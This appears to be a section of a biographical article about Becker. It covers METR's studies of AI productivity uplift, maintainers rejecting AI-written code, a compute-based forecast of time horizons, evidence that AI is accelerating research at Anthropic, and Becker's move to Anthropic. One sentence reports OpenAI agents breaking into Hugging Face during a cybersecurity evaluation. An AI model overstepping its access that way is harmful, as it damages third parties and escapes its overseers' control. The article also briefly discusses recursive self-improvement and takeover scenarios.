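METR's later studies suggest that AI helps much more than the first trial found, although none of them repeats that trial's comparison. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The gap is partly because AI leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project doesn't need one. Becker made a similar point about side projects, where the speedup is in a sense infinite but the added value is often small.

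There are reasons to discount the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. The researchers could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, when the trial was recording a slowdown among a different group.

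In November, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that avoided the refusal problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This speedup compares two generations of AI on one task, and the gain over working without AI could be larger.

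METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company instead. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarized the assessment's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

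Other researchers have moved away from timing tasks. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats such estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues argued that timing familiar work misses what AI newly makes possible. They asked 331 Microsoft developers what they could do with AI that they could not do before. About 45% of the answers described familiar work done faster, and 37% described work that had been out of reach. These are self-reports, and Choudhuri and colleagues cited Becker's trial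 as evidence that such reports can be wrong even about the direction of an effect.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

The first trial's result was surprising partly because the best models of early 2025 could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real open-source problems. An automatic grader scores the benchmark by running tests on the code, but a project's maintainers look for more than working code when they decide whether to accept a change.

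In March 2026, Becker and Rush published a study of this difference with Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, according to the technology news site The Decoder. They had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them (METR, 2026). The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 problems. The reviewers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

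Maintainers can disagree with one another, so the researchers also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. The researchers divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate received an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the original problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on this benchmark was about 50 minutes based on the automatic scores, but about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

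The comparison was harsh on the models because they had a single attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would. It was also lenient, since the reviewers ignored the usual requirement to include tests. METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thought that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The study found only weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, and the newest model it tested dated from 2025.

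Becker had already proposed this explanation in the 2025 talk and discussed the same puzzle in a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab six days after the maintainer study came out. In Becker's account, benchmark scores and the trial's results can both be right because they measure different things. A model that passes the tests half the time gets a good score, but its user still has to check every answer. Becker suggested that developers might need 95% to 99% reliability before they could accept suggestions quickly, though nobody had measured that threshold.

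Becker also argued that tasks within a project depend on one another. AI might do one task faster than a developer but be unable to do the next, which requires knowing how the first was done. The developer would then have to study the AI's work before continuing, and might finish sooner by doing both tasks alone.

The maintainer study supports part of this account, though METR said only that it made the slowdown "slightly less surprising". Unacceptable code explains why AI would save less time than its benchmark scores imply, but the developers in the trial could write the code themselves. To end up slower, they also had to keep using AI when it slowed them down, so their mistaken belief that it was helping is an important part of the explanation.

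## Forecasts, views on risk and the move to Anthropic

Extending METR's time-horizon trend into the future assumes that whatever drove past growth will keep growing at the same rate. One likely driver is compute, the processing power used to train AI models and run experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay longer time horizons. Parker Whitfill of MIT, who later worked with Becker on the study of maintainers' decisions, developed the theory and did most of the analysis and writing. Ben Snodin collected data for one of the tests. Becker guided the project and helped with the analysis and the draft.

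### If compute grows more slowly

In the model, an AI system's ability depends on compute and algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A measures the quality of the algorithms, meaning the methods for designing and training models. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C.

Better algorithms also cost compute, because researchers have to run experiments to find them. Becker gave Latent Space the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantages are much clearer at large scale, so researchers with too little compute might never have noticed them. Whitfill and colleagues borrowed a standard economic model of research:

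growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, because at that rate the benefit of more experiments offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the growth rate of E then halves, the growth rate of A eventually halves too.

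Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training and experiments take constant shares of total compute. The two parts then combine into

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant over those years. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

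Suppose the longest time horizon is 10 hours. Reaching 160 hours, about a working month, takes four doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes seven months. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling takes 14 months and reaching 160 hours takes 56 months.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. One slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. But the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers had to infer many of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They did not consider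 the test decisive.

For the forecast, they reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and converted the dollars into computing operations. For the years to 2030 they used OpenAI's own projections, which The Information had reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows.

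With that slowdown, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. A one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by only two years, because more of the growth towards it happens before the slowdown. That delay rises to seven years if the returns to compute diminish as results for the largest models in the test suggested.

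The forecast depends most on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labor, limits the search for better algorithms. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster without more hardware. In an appendix that adds human researchers to the model, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50% if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. Companies can only hire people so fast, but if AI systems can do the research themselves, the supply of labor could grow much faster and make up for more of the missing compute.

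Becker told Latent Space that the paper gave "an extremely simple picture". He said that some advances in algorithms had needed little compute, and that AI could offset a slowdown by doing more of the work of improving AI, even without a capabilities explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability).

### Becker's views in February 2026

In that February 2026 interview, Becker expected the full automation of AI research to take longer than some METR colleagues did. Becker named Nikola Jurkovic as someone with shorter timelines. Jurkovic had helped with AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years.

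Becker's main reason was that benchmarks cover only a small part of AI research and development. Even a perfect test of whether AI can write new research papers would leave out most of what a lab does. Chips fail constantly, and someone has to go to the data center to fix them. When the cooling breaks down, someone has to call the water company. Becker knew of no benchmark for such work, and thought a lab that had automated 90% of its research might still depend on people for the rest. When one of the hosts suggested listing the ten abilities that matter most, Becker expected that an eleventh, which nobody had thought of, would turn out to be essential.

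Becker would be most concerned by a lab that had fully automated its research and development, because AI could then improve itself without waiting for people. A time horizon of a year would not be enough to establish whether a lab had reached that point. Becker was also unsure whether self-improvement would require only better software or whether AI systems would also have to design chips and perhaps manufacture them. Becker thought a process that included chips would be dangerous too if AI could complete it.

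Becker thought the most informative test would be to give an AI system a lab's resources, tell it to automate AI research and watch what happened. Becker suspected that the models of the time would fail, partly because they managed resources poorly. Becker therefore wanted more research with open-ended goals, and praised AI Village, a project in which groups of AI agents attempt tasks such as running a merchandise shop or organizing an event in a park. Becker also wanted more study of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what models do, including those from everyday use. Everyday transcripts are less controlled than a benchmark, since people choose tasks they expect AI to manage, but there are far more of them.

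Becker did not think current models were catastrophically dangerous, partly because transcripts showed them making obvious mistakes. Slightly weaker models had also been in wide use for six months without causing great harm, so it would be surprising if the next small improvement did. A host objected that new abilities might appear suddenly, in which case the safety of one model would be little evidence about the next. Becker agreed that the argument was "flimsy". Past progress had been steady, which gave Becker some confidence that it would remain so, but Becker could also see why AI's growing share of the research might break the pattern.

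Becker called it "vital" to have expertise independent of the AI companies, and thought the public was getting poor information about what AI agents could do. Claims that an agent had worked for 30 hours, for example, often left out how good the result was and how many attempts had failed.

Becker was more doubtful about prediction markets, despite having once topped Manifold's rankings and being friends with its founders. Becker said that markets could in principle give reliable probabilities for important events such as wars, but that those of the past year had not seemed very valuable to society and that gambling does real harm. Becker was particularly worried about markets in which large firms bet against ordinary people, and thought METR's employees should not bet on AI models at all.

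### What happened next

Becker had favored a seven-month doubling time for time horizons over the four months some people proposed when METR first published the trend. In the interview, Becker conceded that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, counted against the slower trend. Becker cautioned that a jump might come from the particular tasks in METR's suite, and that a year or three of data would be more informative than any one model.

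The later evidence favors the faster trend. METR's revised suite put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

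By November 2026, models could reportedly complete tasks that take people a working week. The seven-month trend implied that this would happen in about 2028. The slowdown predicted in the compute paper does not start until around 2028, but the paper's forecast began from a trend that was already too slow.

METR's study of Anthropic tests the paper's assumptions more directly. Between August 12 and October 29, a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

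The confidence interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of analysis. For example, Lorica noted that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic's earlier progress had been comparatively slow, which makes the recent pace look more exceptional, and its models may have become better at the benchmarks than at other work. METR's overall estimate was a rough doubling, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

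The team concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. In the compute paper's model, a lasting speed-up in progress requires compute to grow faster. The comparison is imperfect because the index is not a time horizon and the paper also includes compute for experiments. But METR tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance, a kind of labor that the paper left out.

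Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much labor such a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. The calculation has three steps:

- Compute and algorithms both contribute to progress. If each used to contribute half and compute growth has not changed, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of two to three times.
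- Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, the increase in labor has to be the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for the present was ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees had given estimates of up to 12 times. Cotra found the agreement striking, but METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. Becker's trial with programmers is another reason for caution, since its participants believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

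Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Becker's reasons for expecting a longer wait still have some support. According to EconoTimes, METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own, and the index covers only work that is easy to check. But AI seems to have sped up research a great deal while people still did part of the work, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's team, like Becker, had not expected substantial acceleration.

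Becker's view that current models were not catastrophically dangerous has held up better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Becker's argument from the lack of serious incidents has been weaker since July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Becker had said that models in wide use were not showing this kind of behavior. The attack was far from a catastrophe, and Cotra considered the findings about Anthropic much more important for judging AI risk.

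### Joining Anthropic

Becker left METR between spring and early September 2026. METR's staff page still listed Becker as technical staff on April 27, but as "Former Technical Staff" by September 5. The page gives no date or reason for the departure.

Manifund, the charitable funder for which Becker had awarded grants, described Becker as "now working at Anthropic" in a post about people it would like to give grant budgets to. It called Becker a "prescient" grantmaker and singled out two early grants, to ChinaTalk and to the work on AI consciousness that became the organization Eleos AI. Manifund hoped to give each person on the list $50,000 if it could raise $2 million, but not everyone had agreed to take part.

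Neither Becker nor Anthropic appears to have announced the move. The start date, job title and reasons for joining are not public, so it is unclear whether Becker still works on evaluation. It is also unclear whether the move reflects any change in Becker's views on independent evaluators or on how soon AI could automate AI research.

Other profiles have not caught up. AI Engineer, for example, introduces Becker as the head of Qally's and a former member of METR's staff.
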